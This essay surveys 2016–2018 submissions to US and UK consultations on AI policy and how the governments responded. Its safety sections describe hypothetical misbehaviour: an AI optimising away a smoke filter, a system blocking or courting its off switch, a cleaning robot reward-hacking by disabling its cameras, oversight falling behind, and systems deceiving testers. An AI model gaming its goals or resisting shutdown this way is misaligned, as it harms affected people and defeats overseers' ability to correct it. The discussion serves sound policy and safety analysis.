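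Nearly everyone wanted the public to trust AI, but they disagreed about where trust comes from. Winfield cited European surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the later survey, 82% of people who had experience with robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those who had none. Those last two figures fit IBM's expectation that trust would grow with use, although people who like robots may also be quicker to try one. Winfield focused instead on airliners, arguing that passengers trust them because regulators certify them strictly and investigators examine every crash. He suggested a similar investigation branch for driverless cars.

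AAAI and UKCRC worried that the public would reject AI as many Britons had rejected genetically modified crops. But they also thought people had good reason to worry that large corporations might come to control the robots and sensors in homes and workplaces and exploit the personal data these devices collect. They wrote that rules on this "will probably require legislation to prevent abuse". None of the big developers had asked for legislation of this kind.

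Other scientific bodies were closer to Google. Peter Donnelly, who wrote to the MPs for the Royal Society (2016), said that human-level AI was "still some time from being developed" and that the right response to risk depended on the application. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for American computing researchers, sent OSTP a summary of a roundtable on AI for social good. Its participants seem to have worried most that public services used AI too little. They cited a system that helped Chicago's health department find children at risk of lead poisoning, and complained that few AI researchers knew how to work on such problems. They also wanted ways to ensure fairness and accountability and to measure a system's effects over time, but loss of control didn't come up.

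### The Future of Life Institute's argument

The Future of Life Institute answered OSTP twice. Richard Mallah signed response 132 and Anthony Aguirre signed response 149, and both are marked "revised version". Much of the text is the same, and the argument has four steps.

The argument begins with the difficulty of stating a goal. When people ask each other for things, they rely on shared knowledge that they leave unstated. A programmer has to state it, and "people cannot reliably think of what they've forgotten to think about". The machine may then follow its instructions exactly but miss their purpose, as when King Midas got his wish and turned his food to gold. Mallah added that adding rules only delays the problem, because the system searches for the next easiest route to its goal.

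People could correct such mistakes if they were watching, but the institute expected oversight to fall behind. An official who reviews 50 decisions a day can check half the work of a system that makes 100, but only one decision in 200 if it makes 10,000. As systems become more complex, the official also understands less of each decision. Organisations are also under pressure to be efficient, which leads them to rely on the system more and hand over control.

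The institute then argued that developers who think they are in a race have an incentive to "cut corners on safety and control". If they do, the quality of the safety research no longer matters much. This part of the argument depends on assumptions about how companies and countries behave, not about what machines will be like. The institute wanted policies that encourage the builders of very powerful AI to cooperate, perhaps through projects shared by several companies or countries.

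The conclusion was that at least 5% of AI funding should go to making systems robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. Aguirre argued for setting this money aside because profits from AI pay for more AI research but little work on safety and ethics, although the public has an interest in both.

That is a good argument for public money, but not for 5% in particular, and neither response gives a source for the figure. The White House's science and technology council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, so the institute's minimum would have been about $55 million a year. A funder could also have met the target without changing much, because robustness research includes work such as making speech recognisers cope with background noise, and companies were already doing plenty of that.

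The two versions differ most on how severe the harm could be. Mallah's version describes people ceding control to systems they don't understand, but doesn't say what the consequences might be. Aguirre's says that safety matters in the short term as it does for any widely used technology, and matters more as AI becomes more powerful and general. It adds that if AI comes to exceed most or all human mental abilities, "safety and value alignment become questions of existential importance".

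In other places, Aguirre's version is milder. Mallah had written that the complexity of these systems "will exceed human understanding quickly", while Aguirre wrote only that this was likely for some of them. Aguirre also added the word "rightly" to the statement that AI researchers had concentrated on making AI more capable.

Apart from an agreement on autonomous weapons, the institute asked the government for money and help with cooperation. In its response to another White House request, the Future of Life Institute (2025) went further, calling for a whistleblower programme for reporting "dangerous signs of AI control loss" and for federal instructions to companies on which security incidents they must always report.

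### How a machine without malice could cause harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had studied the problem for years. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote to OSTP that researchers feared systems that "pursue their programmed goals all too well", rather than a machine that becomes conscious and rebels, as in Hollywood films.

Soares quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, who argued that a system whose goal depends on only k of the n variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. People may care about one of those other variables.

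In an invented example, software runs a chemical plant with the sole goal of maximising output. It can set the smoke filter anywhere from 0 to 10, and the filter uses power that production could use, so output is 100 − 0.1f, where f is the filter setting. Running the filter at full strength would lower output from 100 to 99, which the manager would gladly accept for clean air. But the goal doesn't include clean air, so the software sets f to zero. It would do the same if the filter reduced output by only a thousandth as much. Better optimisation doesn't help, since a more capable system finds the harmful setting sooner.

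Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. A system that earns 10 points for finishing a job and none for being switched off scores higher by blocking the off switch. If the designers award 12 points for being switched off, the system scores higher by getting itself switched off. MIRI wanted research into goals that give a system no reason to do either. In 2016 the problem was confined to theory and toy examples, since no real product had a representation of its own off switch.

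MIRI also wanted research on how to specify goals correctly and make systems pursue them reliably, including a good deal of pure mathematics. It compared this mathematics to probability theory, which mathematicians developed long before machine learning needed it. But it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good in the near future. MIRI, the group most worried about losing control of AI, was therefore at least as cautious about regulation as Google.

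The British institutes also concentrated on research. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute gave the Commons committee joint written evidence. The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) lists Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Oxford institute among the witnesses on 24 May. In a newsletter, MIRI described the theme of that testimony as "the need for robust and transparent AI systems", a need that Winfield or Koene could also have raised.

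The Oxford institute was more specific in its response to the White House. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints part of that response, by the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had started much of the debate. Bostrom called four research topics "shovel ready": supervising systems when feedback is scarce, interrupting them without resistance, stopping them from exploiting loopholes in their goals, and learning what people want from how they behave. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, also wanted public money for research on AI that shares its users' values, so that the field could start early "rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

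The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price raised the long-term question with the MPs in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Price also wrote to OSTP about I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had tried decades earlier to estimate the value of an "ultraintelligent" machine. Good took someone's valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes, 100 thousand million pounds, and multiplied it by a million, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do as much harm as good.

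These institutes wrote about both catastrophe and AI's benefits. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, sent from the Cambridge centre, Beard (2017) began with the benefits and argued that the peers should care about who gets them as well as how large they are.

### The academic reply

AAAI and UKCRC headed one passage of their evidence "The dangers of AI being too dumb rather than too smart". They wrote that superintelligent AI was "many decades away" because 50 years of exponential growth in computing power had not produced similar growth in machine intelligence. They thought the nearer danger was that people would see AlphaGo win and credit other systems with understanding those systems lacked. That warning was sound for the AI of 2016, but the forecast of many decades looked much less certain ten years later.

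Koene also forecast that AI would keep growing for about five years, and that the straightforward uses of pattern matching would then run out. After that, progress would probably depend more on new science than on additional data and processing power. The five years ended in September 2022, just before chatbots built on large language models reached the public. Those models owed much of their progress to more data and processing power.

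Academics who were sceptical about superintelligence still cared about control. In AAAI's response to OSTP, Stephen Smith wrote that most AI researchers doubted Bostrom's scenarios, and that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. He still wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. He also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. Smith had high-speed financial trading in mind, but the Future of Life Institute shared his concern about oversight.

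Henry Lieberman of MIT gave the fullest argument against the long-term groups. He supported research on AI safety, as he did research on car or aviation safety, but told OSTP that the government shouldn't treat AI as an existential threat in the same category as climate change. He thought runaway AI was possible in theory but about "as unlikely as Mary Shelley's Frankenstein".

Lieberman argued that stories like Frankenstein assume people will learn to create an artificial mind but make no progress in controlling it. He expected the two to advance together, because AI research is also research into emotion, motivation and cooperation. By the time anyone could build a machine with general intelligence, they would know how to leave out "the insane aggressiveness of the James Bond villain". He also thought that AI would be the best tool for finding errors in software, so fear of AI could hold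 back the techniques that would make it safe.

Arguing against the idea of a villainous AI does little to answer MIRI, which had said outright that it wasn't worried about rebellion, and the chemical plant's software isn't aggressive. The argument about progress is better. Aircraft became much safer as they became faster, and it would be strange if people learned to build minds without learning anything about directing them.

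Lieberman gave reasons to expect some progress in control, but he did not show that there would be enough of it in time. If control improves because researchers are paid to work on it, his optimism relies on the kind of spending that the Future of Life Institute wanted. The institute argued from incentives that control would lag behind, but it had no measurements to show this.

Lieberman also worried about a military arms race in cyberspace, which he thought was a more real threat than AI spiralling out of control. He asked the government to make America "less competitive". Because this advice was ignored, his confidence that control would keep pace is harder to justify.

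### A paper that both sides could cite

On 22 June 2016, five days before OSTP published its questions, Google announced a paper by its own researchers and others from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) deals with accidents, defined as harmful behaviour that the designer didn't intend, and leaves out deliberate misuse. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, with an imaginary cleaning robot as the example.

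| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The goal is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its cameras, because it earns points for seeing no mess |
| The goal is right, but checking it is expensive | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because it can't ask about every object |
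| The goal is right, but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The goal is right, but the learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Clean a factory with methods it learned in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments and possible remedies for each problem, and described where the remedies fail. One problem was side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while doing another task. Designers can't list every object the robot should leave alone, so they might penalise it for any change to the room, with a larger penalty the further the room gets from its starting state. The robot would then avoid the vase, but it would also have a reason to stop people from moving the chairs.

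A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so the robot has no reason to interfere with the chairs. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how one measures the difference between the two, since a spinning fan may count as constant change or as none. The Future of Life Institute had claimed that people can't write down everything they care about, and machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty in the example of the vase.

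Google's response to OSTP cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example of "rigorous engineering research". The Future of Life Institute cited the paper on oversight and asked for more funding for the paper's research topics. MIRI recommended it too. Amodei and colleagues wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" about superintelligence to discuss accidents productively, which suited Google. They also expected the same problems to become more important as AI grew more capable, as the long-term groups had been saying for years.

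Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed the reaction to the paper in an interview published by Conn (2016), in *Transcript*. Even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears, had praised it. Amodei thought that sceptics had mainly disliked the vagueness of the subject and now had problems they could work on. He also thought that Bostrom was describing the same problems, and that if they arose in a system more powerful than people, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios".

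*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list to introduce safety risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the listed problems with real cases and looked for what the technical definitions leave out.

Amodei told Conn's listeners that his difference with the long-term groups was "more tactical". He wanted to test a system, see which part of a problem it had, change something and test again. Andrew Critch of MIRI had already argued, in a separate response to OSTP, that building something and seeing what happens was useful for the moment but the wrong way to develop a superintelligent machine. He thought researchers needed the habits of computer security, where people search for ways a system could fail before an enemy finds them. Amodei's method works as long as researchers can see a failure and survive it. They can do both when a robot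 hides dirt under a rug, but perhaps not when a system can deceive its testers or do irreversible damage.

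## Civil-liberties and disarmament groups: surveillance, unaccountable decisions and weapons

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents and left deliberate misuse aside. Privacy and disarmament campaigners worried at least as much about systems that do exactly what their owners want, such as a camera network that recognises every face at a demonstration. They also asked whether the people affected could object.

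### Privacy International on profiling

Privacy International, a London non-profit that investigates surveillance, answered the Lords committee on 6 September 2017. In *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee*, Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben (2017) wrote that the group was not against AI and mentioned good uses, such as spotting pests in crops. They were concerned about AI being used to identify and track people, predict or rate their behaviour, make or inform important decisions about them, and gather and share their data.

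Data-protection law separates data about identifiable people from data without names, and AI was blurring that line. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben cited a French study in which machine learning could pick out 75% of phone users in a dataset from two of their apps, and 95% from four. A few apps can be enough because each one rules out most of the remaining people. In a dataset of a million people, three apps might each be on 1% of phones, with no link between who has which. Knowing that someone has the first app would leave 10,000 candidates, adding the second would leave 100, and adding the third would leave one.

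Software can also infer sensitive facts from data that looks harmless. Cambridge researchers had used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 Americans to tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. (These figures are easy to misread. They measure how often the model is right when it compares one person from each group, which is much easier than finding the few gay men in a crowd.)

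Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben objected to profiles whether or not they were accurate. A wrong profile can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, and people who don't know about a profile can't correct it. An accurate profile can reveal what someone wants to keep private. FindFace, a Russian app launched in 2016, matched photographs of strangers to their social-network pages with about 70% reliability, and people had used it to find the real names of sex workers in adult films. At 99% reliability, the app would be more dangerous to those women. Better data, Google's main remedy, would therefore reduce the harm from wrong profiles but increase the harm from accurate ones.

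Better data also would not help with what the pair called "rational discrimination", where the software finds a real correlation that society doesn't want anyone to use. If men really were less reliable at repaying loans, a lender with perfect data would charge them more.

The effect of an error also depends on who is using the system. The submission cited press reports that the US National Security Agency had used machine learning to rate how likely Pakistani phone users were to be terrorists. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% would be excellent for an advertiser, but across Pakistan's population it means flagging about 15,000 innocent people. If the country had a hypothetical 1,000 terrorists and the software found them all, about 94% of the people it flagged would be innocent.

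Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben thought the burden fell on people with little power. Employers interviewed skilled applicants but increasingly used opaque software to sort candidates for low-wage jobs. British police used prediction mostly against street crime and rarely against tax evasion or fraud. People who knew their data could count against them might also censor what they said and did.

### What Privacy International wanted from the law

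The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that would apply from May 2018, had provisions on profiling and automated decisions. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben called them "necessary but not sufficient". They supported the principles that organisations should collect only the data they need and not reuse it for unrelated purposes. But consent means little if people don't realise what software can infer, and some of the law's terms were ambiguous.

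They also wanted campaign groups to be able to complain to regulators without first finding a victim to represent. This matters because people who don't know they have been profiled won't complain. The GDPR let each country decide whether to allow this, and the British government decided against it in 2021.

The GDPR's best-known safeguard covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben were equally worried about decisions "formally attributed to humans" that an opaque system makes in practice. Their example was court risk scores, which a judge may rely on without knowing their limits.

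If a system is opaque because a company keeps it secret, a regulator can order the company to disclose how it works. Disclosure helps much less when the model is too complex for even its designers to understand, as neural networks were. The pair wanted to keep all black boxes out of decisions that are irreversible, significantly affect someone's life or infringe their rights. That rule would have excluded neural networks from a great many public and commercial decisions, at least until someone learned to explain them.

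Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben asked for regulation of the data that goes into AI, the insights it produces, and "how and whether" anyone should use it for consequential decisions. The developers had written almost entirely about how AI should be used rather than whether it should be. Like Google, the two campaigners were impatient with speculation about distant technology, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that it distracted regulators from systems already in use.

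### Few rights groups in Washington

At least two of the 161 responses to OSTP in 2016 came from rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Human Rights Watch. None of the first 45 did. Felten and Lyons mentioned non-profit organisations among the respondents but did not say how many, and that category also includes bodies such as MIRI.

The deadline may be part of the explanation. OSTP allowed 25 days in the middle of summer, while the Lords committee later allowed seven weeks. A company can assign a response to its policy staff, but a small charity may have to drop a court case to write one. Human Rights Watch had its arguments ready because it coordinated an international campaign against autonomous weapons. Still, a short response takes little time, and dozens of private citizens submitted one. The questions probably mattered too, since a group that fights police surveillance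 might not have seen research gaps and data sets as relevant to its work.

CDT's views partly overlapped with those of the companies. It warned that automation does not remove old biases and that data analysis could override civil-rights protections in housing, credit and employment. It traced the problem to partial data and teams that were too alike, and asked for better diagnostic tools and "robust, high-quality data sets", almost exactly as Google did. Its vice-president Lisa Hayes told FedScoop that the group was developing a tool that companies could use to audit themselves. CDT went further than Google on jobs, calling for retraining and possibly financial help for displaced workers.

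### EPIC's petition for another consultation

Two years later, campaigners complained that nobody was consulting the public. In May 2018 the White House held a summit on AI and American industry, with more than 100 people from business and academia, and set up a Select Committee on AI made up of federal officials. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and campaign group, organised a petition to OSTP with the policy arm of the ACM, a society for computing professionals. ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018) describes a request for a formal process through which the public could contribute to the committee's work. The news site MeriTalk reported that six organisations and more than 80 individuals backed the petition, a letter dated 4 July.

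EPIC objected to who got to define the problem. EPIC (2018) called the May meeting "secret" and wrote that officials had ignored accountability, transparency, ethics and fairness. Because the petition was about procedure, people who disagreed about AI itself could support it, which may be why scientific societies signed it.

In September the National Science Foundation announced that it would seek public comment. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the National Science Foundation* (2018) presents this as a result of the petition. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that officials acted because of the petition. The request covered only the federal research plan, which was less than the petitioners had asked for. According to NSCAI, the updated plan of June 2019 kept most of the 2016 version and added an eighth strategy, on expanding partnerships between government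 and the private sector. The petitioners had objected to an industry summit, so they were unlikely to welcome this addition, but the plan did keep its earlier aim of studying ethical and legal effects.

### Who answers for a weapon that chooses its own targets?

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch signed response 140 in the OSTP collection. It concerns fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Wareham wrote that no such weapons existed yet and asked the US government to support a preemptive ban on developing, producing or using them.

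The legal argument starts with two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not launch an attack whose harm to civilians outweighs its military benefit. Wareham argued that both rules need human judgement. A soldier deciding whether someone is surrendering reads tone of voice and body language. Nobody can program a robot for every situation in which it must weigh lives against military advantage. Police forces might adopt the weapons too, and the law on killing is stricter outside war.

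This argument is partly a forecast about technology, and it gets weaker as machines get better at interpreting a scene. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that a machine with no fear or anger might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do.

Wareham's argument about accountability depends less on the state of the technology. A court can't punish a robot, and the commander who sent it may not have intended or foreseen what it did. Criminal liability would probably apply only to someone who used it intending to break the law. In the United States, victims would struggle to sue because the military and its contractors are immune from most lawsuits. A no-fault compensation fund could pay victims' families, but nobody would be held responsible, and commanders would have less reason to be careful.

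Governments could narrow this gap without a ban, for instance by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly or without adequate tests. Such a law would cover a careless commander, but not cases where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still killed the wrong people. The same limit applies to accidents with ordinary weapons.

The last argument relied on the Martens Clause, an old provision in the laws of war that requires states to judge new weapons by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers them. As evidence of public conscience, Wareham cited appeals by 14 Nobel peace laureates, more than 120 religious leaders and thousands of AI and robotics researchers, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Wareham conceded that there was no consensus. The signatures show that many people found the idea shocking, but a representative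 survey would be better evidence of public opinion.

In London, the weapons campaigners Article 36 raised the same subject with the Commons committee in April 2016, and their managing partner, Richard Moyes, testified on 24 May. Article 36's *Ensuring meaningful human control* (2016) summarises the written evidence, in which the group accused the UK of avoiding progress towards an international agreement on how much control people must keep over the use of force. It blamed a policy "driven by defence interests" and asked for a broad review. It also argued that how people share life-and-death decisions with machines would shape society's relationship with computers generally, a link between military and civilian AI that the developers had not made.

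Ten years later, there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference of the 128 states in the UN convention on conventional weapons ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Nine days before the conference ended, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Company commitments have not been a reliable substitute for a treaty. Google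 pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons but dropped the pledge in 2025.

### Power rather than data

The table sets out how each group framed the problem.

| Group | Harm | Cause | Responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy International | Exposure, unfair decisions, self-censorship | Hidden profiling and opaque systems | Companies and governments that hold data | Limits on data; no black boxes in important decisions; stronger routes to redress |
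| CDT | Discrimination; disrupted jobs | Partial data; teams that are too alike | Developers and government | Better data and audits; diverse teams; retraining |
| EPIC | AI policy that neglects fairness and accountability | Officials who consult industry but not the public | White House | Formal public consultation |
| Human Rights Watch | Unlawful killing for which nobody answers | Machines that decide whom to attack | States | A ban in advance |
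| Article 36 | Loss of human control over force | Policy led by defence interests | UK government | Policy review; international agreement on human control |

Apart from CDT, these groups attributed the harm to the power of whoever deploys a system. Google had attributed it mainly to data and tools, and Microsoft did mention concentrated power but offered little to restrain it. If the campaigners were right, serious harm should occur even where the software works well, and the remedy should include restraining the institution as well as fixing the model. Two later cases allow a test, but both are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often such systems cause harm.

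In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force scanned an estimated 500,000 faces and almost immediately deleted the data for those that didn't match. The cameras had probably scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, on a shopping street and at a protest. He sued with the help of the civil-liberties group Liberty and lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful in August 2020.

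The judges objected mainly that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, a defect that would have remained even if the system had been perfectly accurate. The court also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, so this part of the ruling supports both the developers' concern with data and Privacy International's complaint about secrecy. But the judges rejected the argument that the intrusion on Bridges had been disproportionate. The campaigners had identified the legal problem correctly, but South Wales Police rewrote its policy and resumed scanning, and other British forces have since adopted the technology. Whether to ban it outright became a central dispute over the EU's AI law.

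The Dutch childcare benefit case did far more damage. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past claims and gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official checked the claims with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official had no information about why a score was high. Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben had described this situation, in which a person is formally in charge of a decision but can't examine it.

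The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December, the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly because its risk model used nationality in a discriminatory way. The regulator enforced data-protection law only years after families had lost their savings and, in some cases, their homes.

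The software selected only some of the families. Others came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies. Much of the harm came from a strict reading of the law, under which officials could demand the whole benefit back over a small mistake such as a missing signature. A bias audit of the kind that Google and CDT wanted would probably have caught the nationality variable, but it would not have stopped these demands.

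## What the US and UK governments took from the submissions

The White House and the House of Commons committee both published their reports on AI on 12 October 2016. Neither proposed a general AI law, which most companies and several of the researchers had advised against. The companies' lobbying may not explain this, because officials had already said or done much of what the companies recommended. The proposal that is easiest to trace to a submission came from the groups worried about long-term risks.

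### The White House report

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by the White House's science and technology council, made 23 recommendations. The council thought that general AI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The covering letter called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years.

NSTC also argued that the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems it could already see, and fund some research on later ones. These priorities resembled Google's, and MIRI called the result "very promising". But the argument works only if nobody is asking for a policy that would be wasteful if the fears proved groundless. The Future of Life Institute was asking for such a policy, with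 at least 5% of AI funding going to safety. NSTC wanted more basic research but set no share for safety.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House's 2016 report, asked officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and asked companies to warn the government when one was near. Researchers at the White House workshops had suggested three such milestones: one system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method replacing several separate ones, and a model reusing what it had learned on one task for another, such as going from translating Spanish to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models have since shown all three.

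On regulation, NSTC advised officials to check first whether a product's existing rules covered the risk, and to adapt them if they didn't. The OSTP collection contains plenty of similar advice. Google wanted expert agencies to lead on specific uses. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned against "one-size-fits-all rules", and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) saw no need for separate discrimination rules for AI.

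The NSTC wrote that the "general consensus" of respondents was against broad regulation of AI research or practice. It gave no count and cited only a post by Felten and Lyons. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report, so the evidence for the consensus is the officials' own summary. That summary is probably right about most of the organisations, since even MIRI opposed broad regulation, but some respondents wanted new laws.

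NSTC went further than the companies in explaining bias. Google had mostly blamed the data, and Microsoft's Dave Coplin had blamed the programmers. NSTC borrowed an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt in which neither is at fault. A website uses software to detect false names, and the software learns that a first name nobody else has is often invented. If one in 200 members of the majority has a particular first name, about 50 people in a majority of 10,000 will share it. In a minority of 100 people with different names, anyone whose name is equally common within that group is probably the only one who has it. The software will therefore flag real people from the minority more often, even if the data represents the population perfectly.

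The proposed remedies were narrower than the problem. NSTC asked federal agencies to take extra care with systems that help make important decisions about people, and to check that systems states buy with federal grants are fair and sufficiently transparent. These measures could apply to risk scores used by courts, but not to those used by private lenders.

In a footnote on autonomous weapons, NSTC cited the responses from Human Rights Watch and DeepMind. It then recommended a single government policy consistent with humanitarian law, but did not recommend a ban. Most respondents cannot prove that officials knew of their submissions. The footnote shows that officials knew of Human Rights Watch's, but they did not take its advice.

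Several camps could count a recommendation as their own, but each recommendation had another possible origin.

| Recommendation | Who could claim it | Where else it may have come from |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt existing rules, product by product | Google, Engine, SIIA | Work already under way on drones and driverless cars |
| Release more government data for training AI | Google, CDT | President Obama's open-data order of 2013 |
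| Watch for milestones towards general AI | MIRI and other long-term groups | Researchers at the White House workshops |
| Build a field of AI safety engineering | AAAI | The June workshop on safety and control |
| Adopt one policy on autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch, in part | A Pentagon directive of 2012 and later UN talks |

### The Commons report and the commission that MPs wanted

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". The trade body techUK had warned the MPs that over-regulation "at this stage" might stifle innovation, and they may have been following its advice. The similarity is weak evidence of that, though, because people say it is too early to regulate almost every new technology. Google had also called the field "nascent", in the response that OSTP published a week before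 the MPs agreed their text, but the shared word does not show that they copied Google.

The committee's main proposal was a standing Commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would draw up principles, advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress, and organise a public debate.

A few pages earlier, the committee had cited the four long-term groups' joint evidence, which suggested a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock led an inquiry into fertility treatment in the early 1980s, and a law and a regulator followed. The committee also noted that the think tank Future Advocacy had made the same suggestion, and that the innovation charity Nesta had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016. The MPs were already inclined towards such bodies and had persuaded the government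 to accept a Council of Data Ethics. Even so, their footnotes make this the clearest case in either 2016 report of a respondent's idea becoming an official recommendation.

The founders of the Partnership on AI, the companies' joint body, announced it about two weeks after the MPs had agreed the text of their report, too late for the report to include it. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, commented on the partnership in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She found it encouraging that the industry was thinking about risks, but said this "does not absolve the Government of its responsibilities".

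The government did not create the commission in its January 2017 reply. That November, ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar advisory role but was part of a government department. The Royal Society and the British Academy had meanwhile called for a body to oversee the use of data, so the MPs and the long-term groups were only partly responsible for the new centre.

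### The Lords report

The Lords committee, which reported in April 2018, left regulation to the existing regulators and proposed a voluntary code with five principles:

1. AI should serve the common good.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. It should not weaken people's data rights or privacy.
4. Everyone should have the education they need to flourish alongside it.
5. It should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

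The first three overlap with the principles Microsoft had sent to Washington, and with most other lists from those years. Microsoft's list had nothing like the last two.

The peers were much stricter than the companies about black-box systems. They thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions, even if that meant delaying some uses of neural networks. Privacy International had asked for nearly the same thing.

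The UK government replied to the peers in June 2018. It agreed that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate, but it did not put their rule on explanations into law. It also refused to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the peers thought was so demanding that hardly any weapon would meet it.

### How officials summarised 42 responses

EPIC used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the NSCAI notes on the 2018 consultation about the American research plan. The notes are a rare record of what officials took from submissions. They are unsigned, summarize each response in a few bullet points, and list nine "most prominent and consistent themes". The first is public-private collaboration, and the others include bias in data, faster application of AI, the removal of government impediments, and more attention to ethics.

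The list of nine themes doesn't mention safety or loss of control, although the individual summaries show that several respondents raised safety concerns. OpenAI's first request was for investment in safety research. AAAI repeated its call for safety engineering and for limits on the speed and scale of AI. EPIC wanted an obligation to shut down any system that people could no longer control.

The order of the themes is also hard to check. Another part of the notes names nine respondents who wanted to reduce algorithmic bias, but there is no such list for public-private collaboration. (The individual summaries do show Microsoft and several others asking for it.)

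These notes could not have influenced the updated research plan, because their author wrote them after it came out and for a different body. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, had asked for an eighth strategy on legal and regulatory barriers, but officials added one on public-private partnerships instead. That was closer to what Microsoft and its allies had wanted, though the White House may already have favored partnerships after its summit with industry.

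In November 2020, the White House budget office issued the Trump administration's guidance on regulating AI. Federal agencies were to avoid needlessly holding back AI, and to consider guidance, pilot schemes and voluntary standards as alternatives to new rules. They were also to consider fairness, transparency and public participation. The guidance excluded general AI as speculative. That exclusion was closer to the position of James Cooper, the law professor who had told OSTP that policy should not rest on "hypotheticals or remote risks", than to NSTC's milder advice. Administrations of both parties had chosen to regulate AI field by field, so that approach was evidently common in Washington, and it is less likely that any one submission was decisive.

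### Why similar wording does not prove influence

SIIA told OSTP on 22 July 2016 that the biggest worry about AI was that "there might not be enough of it", and NSTC's report that October contains almost the same remark. The remark originated in government, in a speech on 7 July by Jason Furman, the president's chief economist. SIIA credited Furman's council, and NSTC quoted Furman.

Respondents and officials also drew on some of the same sources. Google and NSTC both cited ProPublica's investigation and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author had spoken at a White House workshop. Google's response also mentioned Hardt, who worked at Google. AAAI asked for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and NSTC recommended one, but the idea had already been a common theme at the June workshop, more than three weeks before responses were due.

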